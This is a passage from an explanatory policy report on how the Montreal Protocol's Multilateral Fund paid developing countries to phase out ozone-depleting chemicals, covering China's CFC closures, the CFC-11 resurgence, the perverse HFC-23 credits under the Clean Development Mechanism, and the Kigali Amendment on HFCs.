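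These rules apply separately to each generation of chemicals. A factory that moved from CFCs to HFCs may therefore qualify again when it gives up HFCs, according to the committee's 2025 report, published by UNEP. This may be fair to a firm that adopted what was then an approved substitute, but the Fund can pay to convert the same factory more than once.

### From single factories to national agreements

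In its early years the fund paid to convert factories one at a time. This did not limit a country's total use, because other factories could expand while one was converting. China's use of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by more than 12 per cent a year from 1986 to 1997, according to the World Bank (2014), even though the fund was paying for conversions during the second half of that period. The Bank also found the approach slow and costly.

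Small firms made this worse. Kelly reports that the fund began with large factories that were easy to identify and offered big reductions for the money. That left many small workshops, which were harder to find and cost more to convert per kilogram saved.

In 1995 the secretariat introduced an alternative that let a country receive money for a whole industry. China was interested at once and first used the approach for halons. Its government gained steadier funding and more control over how the money was spent, but China received each year's payment only if it had met that year's target. In 2001 the committee encouraged all recipients to adopt plans for a whole industry or country.

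Under the new approach, China could ask its own firms to compete for the money. Each year firms bid by stating how much they would cut and at what price, and China gave contracts to those with the lowest cost per kilogram. A factory's managers usually know its costs better than officials do, but competition gave them a reason not to inflate their bids, since a firm that asked for too much could lose the contract.

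The multi-year agreements set a national limit for each year and a date for each instalment. China's agreement on HCFCs, published by UNEP, shows what a country must do to be paid. The government must confirm that it has an enforceable system of licences and quotas. If the money is for converting factories, it must also report on a random sample of at least 5 per cent of the production lines converted in the year under review. If a country misses its target, the committee can withhold the next instalment until the country is back on schedule, and can also deduct a fixed amount for every kilogram over the limit. At an illustrative penalty of $10 a kilogram, a country that exceeded its limit by 20 tonnes would lose $200,000.

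The threat of withholding money weakens as the remaining instalments shrink, so the committee asks agencies to hold back a tenth of the money for servicing refrigeration equipment until the last year of an HCFC plan. After that payment, the fund has nothing left to withhold under the plan, and enforcement then depends on the treaty's own rules.

### The closure of China's CFC plants

By the late 1990s China was the world's largest producer of CFCs, because rich countries had ended nearly all their production in 1996. The Executive Committee agreed in March 1999 to pay China $150 million over ten years to reduce its output in stages and close its entire CFC industry. Kelly gives the period as eleven years, probably because she counts both 1999 and 2009.

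Brazil, Canada, China, India, Italy and the United States negotiated the terms as a group. China therefore helped draft the offer it would receive, and India later reached a similar deal for $82 million. The full committee still had to approve both agreements, so the payers could have refused them. The secretariat also hired outside experts to audit the plants in both countries.

China's agreement covered about 45,000 tonnes of annual production, so the price was roughly $3.30 per kilogram. India's was about $3.70. Converting refrigerator factories cost much more, but a producer that closes down doesn't have to buy a new process. It loses what it would have earned before the treaty forced it to stop. The payments were therefore closer to compensation, like the sealskins that Canada and Japan received, than to a bill for new equipment, though the approaching deadline limited how much the plants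 were still worth.

The treaty's own limits set the outer bounds of the schedule:

| Date | What happened or was due |
| --- | --- |
| March 1999 | The committee approved the agreement |
| July 1999 | Treaty limit: freeze at the average for 1995 to 1997 |
| By November 1999 | The committee approved $21.8 million for the first two instalments, including fees |
| January 2005 | Treaty limit: 50 per cent below the average |
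| January 2007 | Treaty limit: 85 per cent below the average |
| July 2007 | China closed its last plants |
| January 2010 | Treaty limit: zero |

Each year's funding depended on meeting that year's target, and at least 85 per cent of the money was still unpaid at the end of 1999, so China had a strong reason to keep to the schedule. The World Bank, as implementing agency, released money according to results, and inspectors verified and certified that firms had dismantled their old equipment. Dismantling mattered because a plant that had only stopped work could have restarted after the last payment.

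The World Bank says that China closed its last six plants on 1 July 2007, two and a half years before the treaty's deadline. The Global Policy Forum counts five plants and says that China kept making about 550 tonnes a year for asthma inhalers, down from a peak of 55,000 tonnes in 1998.

A later agreement on HCFCs addressed a different loophole. These chemicals are also raw materials for other products, a use that the treaty does not limit. A plant could therefore take money to stop selling HCFCs as coolants but keep making them for chemical companies. UNEP (2013) reported that China had agreed to prevent plants that received money from doing this. China was to receive $95 million over four years for the first stage. The fund would verify China's progress before awarding more, and would deduct any interest China had earned on the money.

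### Reporting, ozone offices and non-compliance

The treaty limits quantities that a government can calculate from records. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports. Officials therefore need figures from a small number of chemical plants and from customs, rather than measurements of leaks from millions of refrigerators. They report these figures every year to the treaty's secretariat and provide similar information to the fund. This works well if the records are honest, but it can miss a secret plant, as illegal production of CFC-11 in China later showed.

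Many governments had nobody to collect these figures, so the fund pays for national ozone offices, whose staff gather data, prepare plans and help run import licensing. By November 1999 the committee had approved $25 million for this work in 104 countries, an average of about $240,000 each since the fund began. Members had not included these offices in their original list of incremental costs, but the committee added them because converting factories was of limited use if a government could not control what crossed its borders.

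The fund also used its money to get laws passed. In 1999 the committee approved 26 plans for managing refrigerants, which included training for technicians and customs officers. It would pay only once a country had legal controls on imports. Some agencies complained that such conditions were delaying projects to recover and recycle refrigerants. The committee kept the requirement and asked the agencies what governments were doing to pass the laws sooner.

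A country that breaks the treaty's limits faces a separate non-compliance procedure. Another member or the secretariat can raise the case, or the country can report itself. A ten-member Implementation Committee examines the reasons and looks for a solution, which usually involves a plan with dated targets. It then makes a recommendation to the full membership, which decides. The members can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, including access to the fund and the right to trade in the chemicals. A government that reports its own difficulties early may therefore get help before it faces punishment.

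A country can break a promise to the fund without breaching the treaty, because it may have agreed to cut faster than the treaty requires. China missed its country programme's voluntary targets for 1996, three years before its first binding limit. It faced no treaty penalty, but it wanted more money from the fund and changed its methods. By 1999 it had met the freeze on CFCs.

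## What did the ozone payments achieve, and where did compliance fail?

By 2025 the Multilateral Fund had approved $4.49 billion for developing countries and paid out $3.90 billion. According to the fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, its projects have eliminated 510,094 tonnes of ozone-depleting production and consumption, weighted by the damage each chemical does. Developing countries met nearly all of their deadlines. But Russia, which could not draw on the fund, kept making CFCs for years after it should have stopped. And emissions of one CFC rose again in eastern China after the fund had paid to close the country's CFC industry.

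### Results and cost

By May 2025, the Fund's projects had eliminated 498,605 weighted tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, slightly more than the 488,766 the Executive Committee expected when it approved the projects, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025). These totals add production to consumption, so a tonne of CFCs that China both made and used can count twice. Consumption alone fell by 293,228 tonnes.

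The committee had approved $4.28 billion by then, or about $8,600 for each weighted tonne removed. The total includes the agencies' fees and some early spending on HFCs, which do not deplete ozone. UNEP's figures show that the cost per tonne differed widely between regions.

| Region | Weighted tonnes eliminated | Approved, $ million | Dollars per tonne |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asia and the Pacific | 407,700 | 2,623 | 6,400 |
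| Latin America and the Caribbean | 59,193 | 715 | 12,100 |
| Europe | 9,264 | 135 | 14,600 |
| Africa | 22,448 | 446 | 19,800 |

Asia's costs look low partly because closing the large chemical plants in China and India cost so little per tonne. The fund's figures include no such plants in Africa. Every country also needs an ozone office, trained customs officers and import controls, however few ozone-depleting chemicals it consumes.

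The chemicals are also greenhouse gases, and the fund says it has avoided emissions at a cost of seven cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. That cost is based on 51.1 billion tonnes avoided between 1995 and 2021. The fund also gives a much smaller figure, 2.2 billion tonnes, for the baseline consumption that developing countries gave up. The larger figure probably includes growth in use that would otherwise have occurred. Using the smaller figure, the cost is a little under $2 per tonne, which is still very low.

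The fund now has more money than it can readily spend. Its expert panel estimated that it would need $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Australia and the United States objected that the previous budget had far exceeded what recipients needed. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years, the Ozone Secretariat reported.

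### Did developing countries meet their deadlines?

UNEP's *2012: a success in the making* reports that by 2011, a year after their CFC deadline, developing countries had virtually ended their use of CFCs and halons and cut their consumption of all ozone-depleting substances by more than 87 per cent. Most of the treaty's members, rich and poor, met most of their targets well ahead of schedule.

Individual projects often ran late, taking 31 months on average instead of the planned 24, according to MOPAN's *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2020). MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses the international organisations they fund, found that the delays had not stopped countries from meeting the treaty's limits. The treaty's members found no Article 5 country in breach at their annual meetings in 2017 and 2018.

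HCFCs are the last large group of ozone-depleting chemicals that developing countries have to eliminate. These countries had to cut HCFCs by 67.5 per cent by 2025 and must reach 97.5 per cent by 2030. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) confirms that they are ahead of schedule. But the agency, a campaign group that investigates environmental crime, is worried because their reported production has exceeded their consumption every year since 2014. Exports do not count as consumption, so the gap should equal their exports to developed countries. If it does not, someone is failing to record shipments.

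North Korea is the clearest case of a developing country that missed its limits and did not recover. In 2020 it promised to stop making HCFCs by 2023, but in 2023 it still made 24.77 weighted tonnes. It also used 57.76 tonnes that year, against a limit of 33.20. The members warned it repeatedly and got no explanation. In November 2025 they banned all HCFC trade between North Korea and other members under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12*, the first time they had suspended a member's trading rights.

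The trade ban addresses only part of the problem. In 2024 North Korea consumed 51.43 tonnes and produced 21.61, so it must have imported about 30 tonnes. If every exporter obeys the ban, North Korea's consumption should fall far below the limit. But its production was also too high, and a trade ban does not directly stop a country from making chemicals for its own use.

### How much of this did the money cause?

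Reviewers have generally praised the fund, but none of the main evaluations measured what would have happened without it.

The World Bank's 2004 evaluation found that the Bank had eliminated its share of the chemicals for about $4,900 a tonne, while the fund as a whole expected to pay about $6,300. This is weak evidence that the Bank managed projects better, because it had concentrated on large factories in large countries. COWI compared the three main agencies in 1995, allowing for project size, and found no significant difference in cost. The Executive Committee's price ceilings would have made their costs similar anyway.

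Kelly criticised the fund for having no formal monitoring and evaluation system until 1997, six years after it opened. She also thought it should have planned for small firms from the beginning.

For its assessment of the Multilateral Fund from 2017 to mid-2019, MOPAN reviewed 64 documents, interviewed staff at the fund and its four agencies, and surveyed partners from 26 countries. It concluded that the fund's spending could possibly be "the most effective international expenditure to date". But it warned against confusing the fund's effect with the treaty's, since most of the reduction in ozone-depleting substances took place in countries that received no money.

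MOPAN was much less impressed by how the fund evaluated itself. A single official did the work, and the head of the secretariat had some control over that official's travel, choice of consultants and reports. The evaluations checked whether projects had met their targets but seldom explained why or why not. Project proposals did not explicitly analyse the risks that could undo the projects' results. The committee adopted a new policy in May 2025 that gives the evaluation officer more independence.

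The fund's effect is hard to isolate, partly because every country eventually joined the treaty and nearly all developing countries received help, which leaves no obvious comparison group. When a foam factory finishes its conversion, the fund counts all of its former CFC use as eliminated. Some of these factories might have converted without a grant, because substitutes had become cheaper or foreign customers wanted products without CFCs. Grants can explain less of the reduction where substitutes were cheap, and the World Bank's World Development Report had already observed in 1993 that industry was finding many substitutes at modest cost.

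The effect of national policy is even harder to separate from that of the fund's payments. Kelly attributed China's progress to its regulations, pricing policies and penalties, and to the small number of producers it had to control. But the fund paid for the offices that drafted such rules and often made its grants conditional on them. Treating national laws as a rival explanation would therefore credit governments with some of the fund's own work. The number of tonnes eliminated is a good measure of what the funded projects delivered, but it probably overstates the reduction caused by the payments alone.

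### Russia's missed deadline

The treaty classed Russia as a developed country, so it had to stop making CFCs by 1996 and could not receive money from the fund. Its economy had shrunk drastically after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine told the other members that they could not meet the deadline.

Russian plants kept making CFCs as legal supplies were running out in the West. The United States also taxed CFCs heavily, which made smuggling more profitable. Trade in recycled CFCs was still legal, so smugglers could label new CFCs as recycled and sell them to people who serviced old air conditioners and refrigerators.

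The other members responded by restricting Russia's exports of the chemicals, while the Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, paid to convert factories in Russia and other former communist countries. This reduced demand for the chemicals but did not close the plants that made them. In 1998 ten countries pledged about $19 million for a special World Bank programme to close those plants, and production ended in December 2000, almost five years late.

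Russia had accepted the same limits as rich countries without having their money, and it stopped production only after others paid. Its CFC industry had already shrunk greatly by then, so the payment may have brought forward a closure that was coming anyway. Even so, the treaty divided countries into those that pay and those that receive, and it made no provision for a large producer like Russia that could neither pay nor receive.

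### The return of CFC-11

CFC-11 was widely used to make insulating foam. Governments had reported ending production by 2010, and emissions should have kept falling as old foam released its remaining CFC-11. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions had instead been rising for several years. They inferred this from the amount of CFC-11 in the air, which was falling more slowly than expected.

Remote stations can detect a global rise in CFC-11, but finding the source requires stations close to it. Two stations, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, were close enough that their readings jumped when the wind carried polluted air from the source. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes how the researchers then used weather data to simulate where each plume had come from.

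Rigby and colleagues' *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019) estimated that eastern China emitted 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. The standard deviation was 3,000 tonnes, so there is roughly a one in three chance that the true increase differs from the estimate by more than that. The increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in emissions. The researchers found no significant increase in any other eastern Asian country that the monitoring stations could observe.

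Producers must have made much more CFC-11 than escaped, because foam traps most of it for years. MOPAN cites an estimate by the treaty's expert panel that producers would have needed to make 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year from 2012 to explain the emissions worldwide. The fund had paid China to close a CFC industry that made about 45,000 tonnes a year. Illegal production may therefore have been about as large as the legal production it replaced, although nobody has shown that all of it was in China.

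In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among Chinese foam makers, according to its *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. Many of them were in the area that scientists later identified as a source of the emissions. The agency also had foam from three Chinese companies tested, and every sample contained CFC-11. It suspected that some suppliers were exporting foam ingredients with the chemical already mixed in. Caixin Global's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019) reported that China was still disputing the evidence in June 2019.

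Emissions were already falling by then. In 2019 eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes, give or take 1,000, which was no more than before the rise. Global emissions also returned to roughly their 2008 to 2012 average, and about 60 per cent of that fall probably came from eastern China, according to Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline*. The timing suggests that exposure led the authorities to enforce the ban or frightened producers into stopping, but we cannot determine which from air measurements. Some of the illegally made CFC-11 is probably still in foam in buildings and appliances, and will leak out over the coming decades, according to the University of Bristol.

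### Why paying the government was not enough

The fund made its agreement with China's government, and the money went to the owners of known plants. Anyone who later opened a secret plant had promised the fund nothing and had no grant to lose. The secret plant's owner would keep the profit from cheating, while the government risked its reputation and future payments.

Converted foam factories were also more likely to return to CFC-11 than they had seemed. The expert panel thought that foam makers had probably switched back to it from an HCFC that had replaced it. The treaty's limits on HCFCs began to bind developing countries in 2013, at about the time CFC-11 emissions started to rise. If those limits made HCFCs scarcer or more expensive, they may have made it more profitable to violate the earlier ban on CFCs.

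The fund was paying China's government to phase out HCFCs throughout this period, so the government had money to lose. But the threat of losing it could make officials search for illegal plants only if they thought someone else might find those plants. The fund's checks gave them little reason to think so, because its inspectors and auditors worked from official lists and records, which would not show a secret factory.

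A payment to a government therefore pays for both the closures and the government's promise to police its own firms. Policing is much harder to verify than closures, and it has to continue after the last instalment. MOPAN concluded that the fund could no longer assume its results would last and needed to pay more attention to what happened after its programmes ended.

### Monitoring from the air

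The main weakness of official records is that producers can leave emissions out of them. Measuring the air can detect those emissions, but it is slow. Emissions began rising around 2013, but scientists did not report the rise until 2018 or trace it to eastern China until 2019. They had identified only a region, so investigators and local officials still had to find the factories responsible.

Monitoring coverage is also uneven. The researchers could trace much of the rise to eastern China because there were stations downwind, but they could not locate the rest. A similar operation in a region without stations might add to the global total without anyone learning where it was.

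Measurements and reports can differ without anyone cheating. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, which is used to make CFC-11, also stayed higher than reported production could explain. Scientists attributed much of the excess to contaminated land and to industrial processes that release the chemical as a by-product, which governments did not have to report. The members are now trying to explain a similar gap for HFC-23.

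In July 2026 the Executive Committee set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects to improve regional monitoring and $1.8 million to keep three existing stations running, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). These sums are small compared with the $150 million that the fund agreed to pay for closing China's CFC plants.

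Money is only part of the difficulty, because a country that hosts a station may be helping others gather evidence against itself or its neighbours. In November 2026, the members discussed who would run new stations, share the data and bear any liability. They agreed the issue was important but could not settle the arrangements for host countries, and adopted no decision.

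## How did payments to destroy HFC-23 encourage its production?

HFC-23 is a waste gas that forms when factories make HCFC-22, a coolant that replaced some CFCs. It does not harm the ozone layer, but it is a very strong greenhouse gas. It is cheap to burn, and from 2006 factories in developing countries earned credits for the HFC-23 they destroyed. The credits were worth so much more than the cost of destruction that making the gas became profitable, and several plants seem to have made more of it than they otherwise would have.

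The payments came through the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), part of the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that limited the emissions of most rich countries from 2008 to 2012. Governments and companies in those countries could meet part of their limits by buying credits from projects in developing countries. Each credit represented one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an equivalent amount of another gas, that a project had kept out of the air. The reduction had to be "additional", meaning it would not have happened without the credits, so each project needed an estimated baseline, the emissions that would have occurred without it.

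### What a tonne of HFC-23 was worth

The legal scholar Michael Wara drew attention to the problem in *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (2007) and set out the arithmetic in *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential* (2008). The scheme treated a tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, based on the warming each causes over a century. Wara assumed that a plant makes 3 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 and that credits sell for €10. A unit able to destroy 200 tonnes of HFC-23 a year would cost €590,000 a year.

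| | Per tonne of HFC-23 | Per kilogram of HCFC-22 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credits earned | 11,700 | 0.351 |
| Value at €10 a credit | €117,000 | €3.51 |
| Cost of destruction | €2,950 | €0.09 |
| Left over | €114,050 | €3.42 |

The credits were worth about forty times what it cost to earn them and more than twice as much as the coolant, which sold for about €1.60 a kilogram.

Schneider and Graichen had warned the scheme's officials in 2004 that even at $3 a credit, the payments would cut the cost of making HCFC-22 by about $1 a kilogram, or 60 per cent. Their figures imply that a kilogram cost roughly $1.70 to make. At €10 a credit, a plant could therefore have made HCFC-22, thrown it away and still made a profit.

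Wara estimated that destroying all the HFC-23 that developing countries emitted would cost about $31 million a year, and that rich countries would probably pay between €250 million and €750 million for it. That range may be too low, because the nineteen plants in the scheme expected to earn 81.8 million credits a year, worth €818 million at €10 each.

The equipment may have cost more than Wara thought. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) cites an initial investment of $13.6 million per plant, compared with Wara's €3 million. Even at the higher price, the equipment would have cost only about 50 cents per credit, because the nineteen plants had received 540 million credits by July 2015, a third of all those the scheme had issued.

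### How the rules set the baseline

The CDM's Executive Board knew that factories might make HCFC-22 just to earn credits for destroying the HFC-23 waste, so it admitted only plants that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004. Each year, a plant could earn credits for the smallest of three amounts: the HFC-23 it actually made, its HCFC-22 output that year multiplied by its past waste rate, and its highest past HCFC-22 output multiplied by the same rate. The rate used could not exceed 3 per cent.

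Suppose a plant's highest past output was 10,000 tonnes and its past waste rate was 3 per cent. The table shows what the plant could earn at €10 a credit.

| What the plant does | HFC-23 made, tonnes | HFC-23 that earns credits, tonnes | Value of credits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats its past record | 300 | 300 | €35.1 million |
| Cuts its waste rate to 2% | 200 | 200 | €23.4 million |
| Lets its waste rate rise to 4% | 400 | 300 | €35.1 million |
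| Cuts its output to 8,000 tonnes | 240 | 240 | €28.1 million |
| Raises its output to 12,000 tonnes | 360 | 300 | €35.1 million |

The plant gains no credits by exceeding the limits, but it loses millions if it falls below them. Without credits, its managers would want to reduce the waste rate, because making HFC-23 uses up energy and raw materials.

The American company DuPont had cut its HFC-23 output to 1.3 per cent of its HCFC-22 output, and argued that the scheme should not pay for anything above that rate. The plants' backers replied that the plants lacked the capacity to match DuPont's efficiency. The board compromised on 3 per cent, a rough average for developing countries. At €10 a credit, the difference between 1.3 and 3 per cent was worth €1.99 for every kilogram of HCFC-22 produced.

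A plant could also gain by raising its output while the baseline was being set. Wara found that output at the participating plants grew by 50 per cent over the baseline period, compared with the 33 per cent analysts had expected. He could not tell whether the plants were anticipating credits or responding to demand. The plants' average reported waste rate was 2.99 per cent, almost exactly the maximum. This is weak evidence of manipulation by itself, because the board had chosen the maximum to match typical plants.

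### Did plants make more waste to earn credits?

A better test compares the same plant at times when it could and could not earn credits, since its equipment stays much the same. Schneider (2011) made this comparison in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, using data from registered projects. The plants made significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for destroying it. The scheme's rules also seemed to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they produced.

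The campaign group Carbon Market Watch (2010), then called CDM Watch, had cited plant records when asking the board for stricter rules. Most plants ran at waste rates just above the level at which they earned the most credits. Two plants ran at much lower rates when they could not claim credits, then went above that level when they could. Several others had achieved low rates without payment. The Environmental Investigation Agency added that several plants produced exactly as much HCFC-22 each year as qualified for credits, although their output had previously been lower or more variable.

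The campaigners' evidence includes a direct before-and-after comparison for only two plants. But demand does not easily explain the output figures, because customers had no reason to want exactly the amount that earned the most credits.

The World Bank, which had invested in the credits, rejected the accusation. According to Eco-Business' *W.Bank defends controversial HFC carbon-cut plants*, the bank cited research suggesting that plants outside the scheme were less efficient than those inside it. Carbon Market Watch thought the plants outside were probably more efficient. Schneider's comparison avoids this dispute because it does not depend on differences between plants.

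The Bank also argued that plants earned no more from credits than from selling HCFC-22. This was plausible for Chinese plants, because China took 65 per cent of their credit revenue. At €10 a credit, they kept about €1.23 per kilogram of HCFC-22, which sold for €1.60. But Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010) put the profit from credits at up to five times the profit from HCFC-22. Both claims could be true, since the first compares revenue and the second compares profit. An extra €1.23 per kilogram would still be a strong reason to produce more HCFC-22.

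Finally, the Bank argued that China made far more HCFC-22 than the credited plants did, which suggested real demand for it. If so, other factories might have made the same coolant anyway and emitted their own HFC-23. Carbon Market Watch accepted that this effect was harder to assess.

Munnings and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the scheme did not increase total emissions. They studied twelve plants in China and Mexico from 2006 to 2013. If a plant receives credits for destroying 300 tonnes of HFC-23 but would have emitted only 200, the credits let buyers emit more than the plant saved. If the plant later grows and destroys 400 tonnes but still gets credits for 300, the other 100 tonnes of reductions earn no credits. They found it likely that these two errors nearly cancelled out across the plants. Their result depends on estimates of what each plant would have emitted without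 the scheme. Even if it is correct, buyers could have had the same reductions for a small fraction of the money.

### Why the board kept paying

By 2010 the board had admitted that HFC-23 emissions might have been lower without the scheme. It then issued 17.8 million more credits to twelve projects, according to Eco-Business' *Is the Clean Development Mechanism adding to the production of pollutants?*

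Calel's comment on Schneider, also titled *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011), uses a simple game to explain why the board might pay even when it knows the true baseline. An owner first decides whether to start a polluting project, and the board then decides whether to give it credits. Suppose the project would emit 100 units of gas without equipment to destroy it, 1 unit with the equipment, and nothing if it never started. The board would prefer that the project not start. Once it is running, however, granting credits cuts emissions from 100 units to 1. The owner expects the board to grant them and starts the project.

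The board can threaten to refuse to pay, but the threat is not credible. Calel argues that repeating the game does not help, because an owner who always produces gets the best result every time. This problem arises when the owner bears little of the harm and destruction is cheap and effective, as was the case with HFC-23.

The board had a little more power than it does in the game, since it did keep new plants out of the scheme. But those plants then had no reason to destroy their HFC-23, so they released it. China wanted the scheme to include new plants, but the European Union opposed including them.

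In November 2011 the board cut the credits for HFC-23 by two-thirds, PR Newswire reported. The cut matched an option in the CDM Methodologies Panel's *Approaches for AM0001* that set a maximum waste rate of 1 per cent. Another option allowed 1.2 per cent if the owner also burned the gas from production lines that earned no credits. CDM Watch (2011) had wanted 0.2 per cent, and a limit based on a plant's average past output instead of its highest.

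The change did not apply to projects partway through their crediting periods. A plant in Ulsan, South Korea, could still get up to 4.3 million credits under the old rules, because the board had backdated its renewal.

### What happened when the credits stopped

According to SME Times, the European Union decided to stop accepting HFC-23 credits in its emissions trading scheme after April 2013, partly because of the evidence against the projects. Crediting periods also ended that year for seven of the twelve plants that Munnings and colleagues studied.

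Unless the law required destruction, the owner of a plant that could not sell credits could save money by releasing HFC-23 instead of destroying it. The savings were small, because running a destruction unit cost between $35,000 and €200,000 a year in the two studies.

The credits also gave China a reason not to pass such a law. If plants had to destroy HFC-23 anyway, the reductions would no longer be additional and the credits would stop. The government's 65 per cent tax gave it a large share of the credit revenue, which Wara put at more than $2 billion.

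Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs, has required its members to destroy HFC-23 as far as possible. But *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024) found that measured emissions were still several times higher than reported ones.

The gap between reported and measured emissions remains large. TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) shows that countries reported making 23,809 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024 and releasing only 1,003 tonnes, most of it in China. Air measurements suggest that the world emitted about 14,000 tonnes. Other known sources could account for 500 to 2,500 tonnes, which leaves about 10,000 tonnes unexplained. That is equivalent to almost 150 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, based on a newer estimate that a tonne of HFC-23 has 14,800 times the warming effect of a tonne of carbon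 dioxide.

According to NRDC, an American environmental group, the gap appeared after 2014, when reported emissions fell sharply but measured emissions did not. The timing fits the suspicion that plants switched off their destruction units when the credits ended, but this is unproven because nobody has traced the missing gas to particular plants. TEAP found no new source large enough to explain the gap and questioned whether countries were reporting all their emissions. IISD reported in 2024 that studies by the treaty's scientific panel suggest unreported emissions in China explain a substantial part of the gap.

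In November 2026 the treaty's members encouraged countries to share emissions data from air measurements and asked the scientific panel for more analysis, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Sharing is voluntary, so a country whose plants are releasing the gas can withhold its data.

### Paying a market price or paying the cost

The CDM paid the same price for every tonne, however little it cost to avoid, whereas the Multilateral Fund pays an agreed incremental cost. For the unit Wara describes, which destroys 200 tonnes of HFC-23 a year, the market would pay €23.4 million annually at €10 a credit, while a fund covering the cost would pay €590,000. Wara and Calel both suggested a fund as an alternative. The Environmental Investigation Agency similarly argued for using public money for cheap reductions and carbon markets for expensive ones.

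The market price did have the advantage of drawing in nearly all the HCFC-22 capacity that developing countries had in 2005. Buyers also did not need to find the plants or audit their costs, both of which a fund has to do.

A payment to end a harm becomes a perverse incentive when it exceeds the cost of causing more of the harm and then ending it. Paying only the agreed cost removes most of that profit, but if the baseline depends on the recipient's own record, whoever causes the most harm before the record closes can still claim the most money. A payer can avoid this by basing the baseline on a date that has already passed or on an outside standard, such as DuPont's waste rate. However, a past date excludes newcomers, who may go on causing harm, and an outside standard may offer too little to attract the least efficient plants.

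Under the CDM, a government would also have lost the credits if it had required factories to destroy HFC-23, whereas the Multilateral Fund often refused to pay until a government had passed the laws needed to control the chemicals.

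## Did paying for compliance work again for climate change?

Since 2016 the Multilateral Fund has also paid developing countries to limit HFCs, the coolants that replaced CFCs and HCFCs. Almost all the treaty's members have met their first HFC targets. Rich countries have promised far larger sums to help poorer ones burn less coal and clear less forest, but the results have been weaker. Much of that money came as loans, governments never agreed on how to count it, and the United States withdrew many of its pledges.

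### The Kigali Amendment

In 2016 the world's use of HFCs, which warm the climate but do not deplete ozone, was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. That October, after seven years of negotiations, the Montreal Protocol's members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFCs. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), HFC emissions would otherwise have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050.

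The amendment split developing countries into two groups. Group 2 consists of India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the six Arab monarchies of the Gulf. A few former Soviet states have slightly later dates than other developed countries.

| | Most developed countries | Group 1: most developing countries | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline years | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| First limit | 10% cut in 2019 | Freeze in 2024 | Freeze in 2028 |
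| Next limit | 40% cut in 2024 | 10% cut in 2029 | 10% cut in 2032 |
| Final limit | 85% cut in 2036 | 80% cut in 2045 | 85% cut in 2047 |

India had proposed a freeze in 2031, because air conditioning was only beginning to spread there. It settled for 2028, four years after most developing countries. The Gulf states, which feared the substitutes would work badly in extreme heat, got the same dates and an exemption for some air conditioners in very hot countries. Members may also give Group 2 another two years if its cooling industries grow faster than expected.

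Before the meeting, a group of rich countries offered $27 million if the amendment set an early enough freeze, and private donors offered another $53 million. These sums were small. The main offer, as in London in 1990, was that the fund would pay the agreed incremental costs. The trade ban was a more distant threat this time, since members do not have to stop trading HFCs with countries outside the amendment until 2033.

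By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment (allAfrica, *Rwanda*, 2026), including the United States, China and India (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, *10 Years After Kigali*, 2026). Of the ten Group 2 countries, only Iran, Iraq and Qatar had not ratified it. The late dates therefore seem to have brought in most of the reluctant countries, as intended.

World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. By then the fund had begun paying for national plans, and by late 2026 it had approved $174.5 million for the first stage of these plans in 91 countries, or about $1.9 million per country.

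These results are encouraging, but the first targets for developing countries were easy. A country's baseline is its average HFC use in the baseline years plus 65 per cent of its old HCFC baseline, which leaves room for equipment to switch from HCFCs to HFCs. Suppose a country used 100 units of HFCs a year in the baseline years and the HCFC allowance adds 30. The freeze sets its limit at 130, and the 10 per cent cut lowers the limit only to 117. The country could meet both targets while using more HFCs than it did in the baseline years.

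HFC use in developing countries began to fall in 2023, the first year after the Group 1 baseline years ended. Companies may have been cutting back ahead of the freeze, or they may have stopped a build-up intended to raise the baseline. Group 2 countries had an even better opportunity for such a build-up, because they knew in 2016 that their use in 2024 to 2026 would determine their limits.

Reported totals can also miss emissions, as they seem to have done with HFC-23. That gap has lasted so long that some delegates fear it will damage trust between members, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

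### Why the fund's budget fell in 2026

The members gave the fund its largest budget ever for 2024 to 2026. Three years later they cut it by more than a quarter.

| | $ million |
| --- | --- |
| Budget for 2024–2026 | 965 |
| Experts' final estimate of needs for 2027–2029 | 1,230–1,692 |
| Budget agreed for 2027–2029 | 695 |
| New contributions within that budget | 360 |
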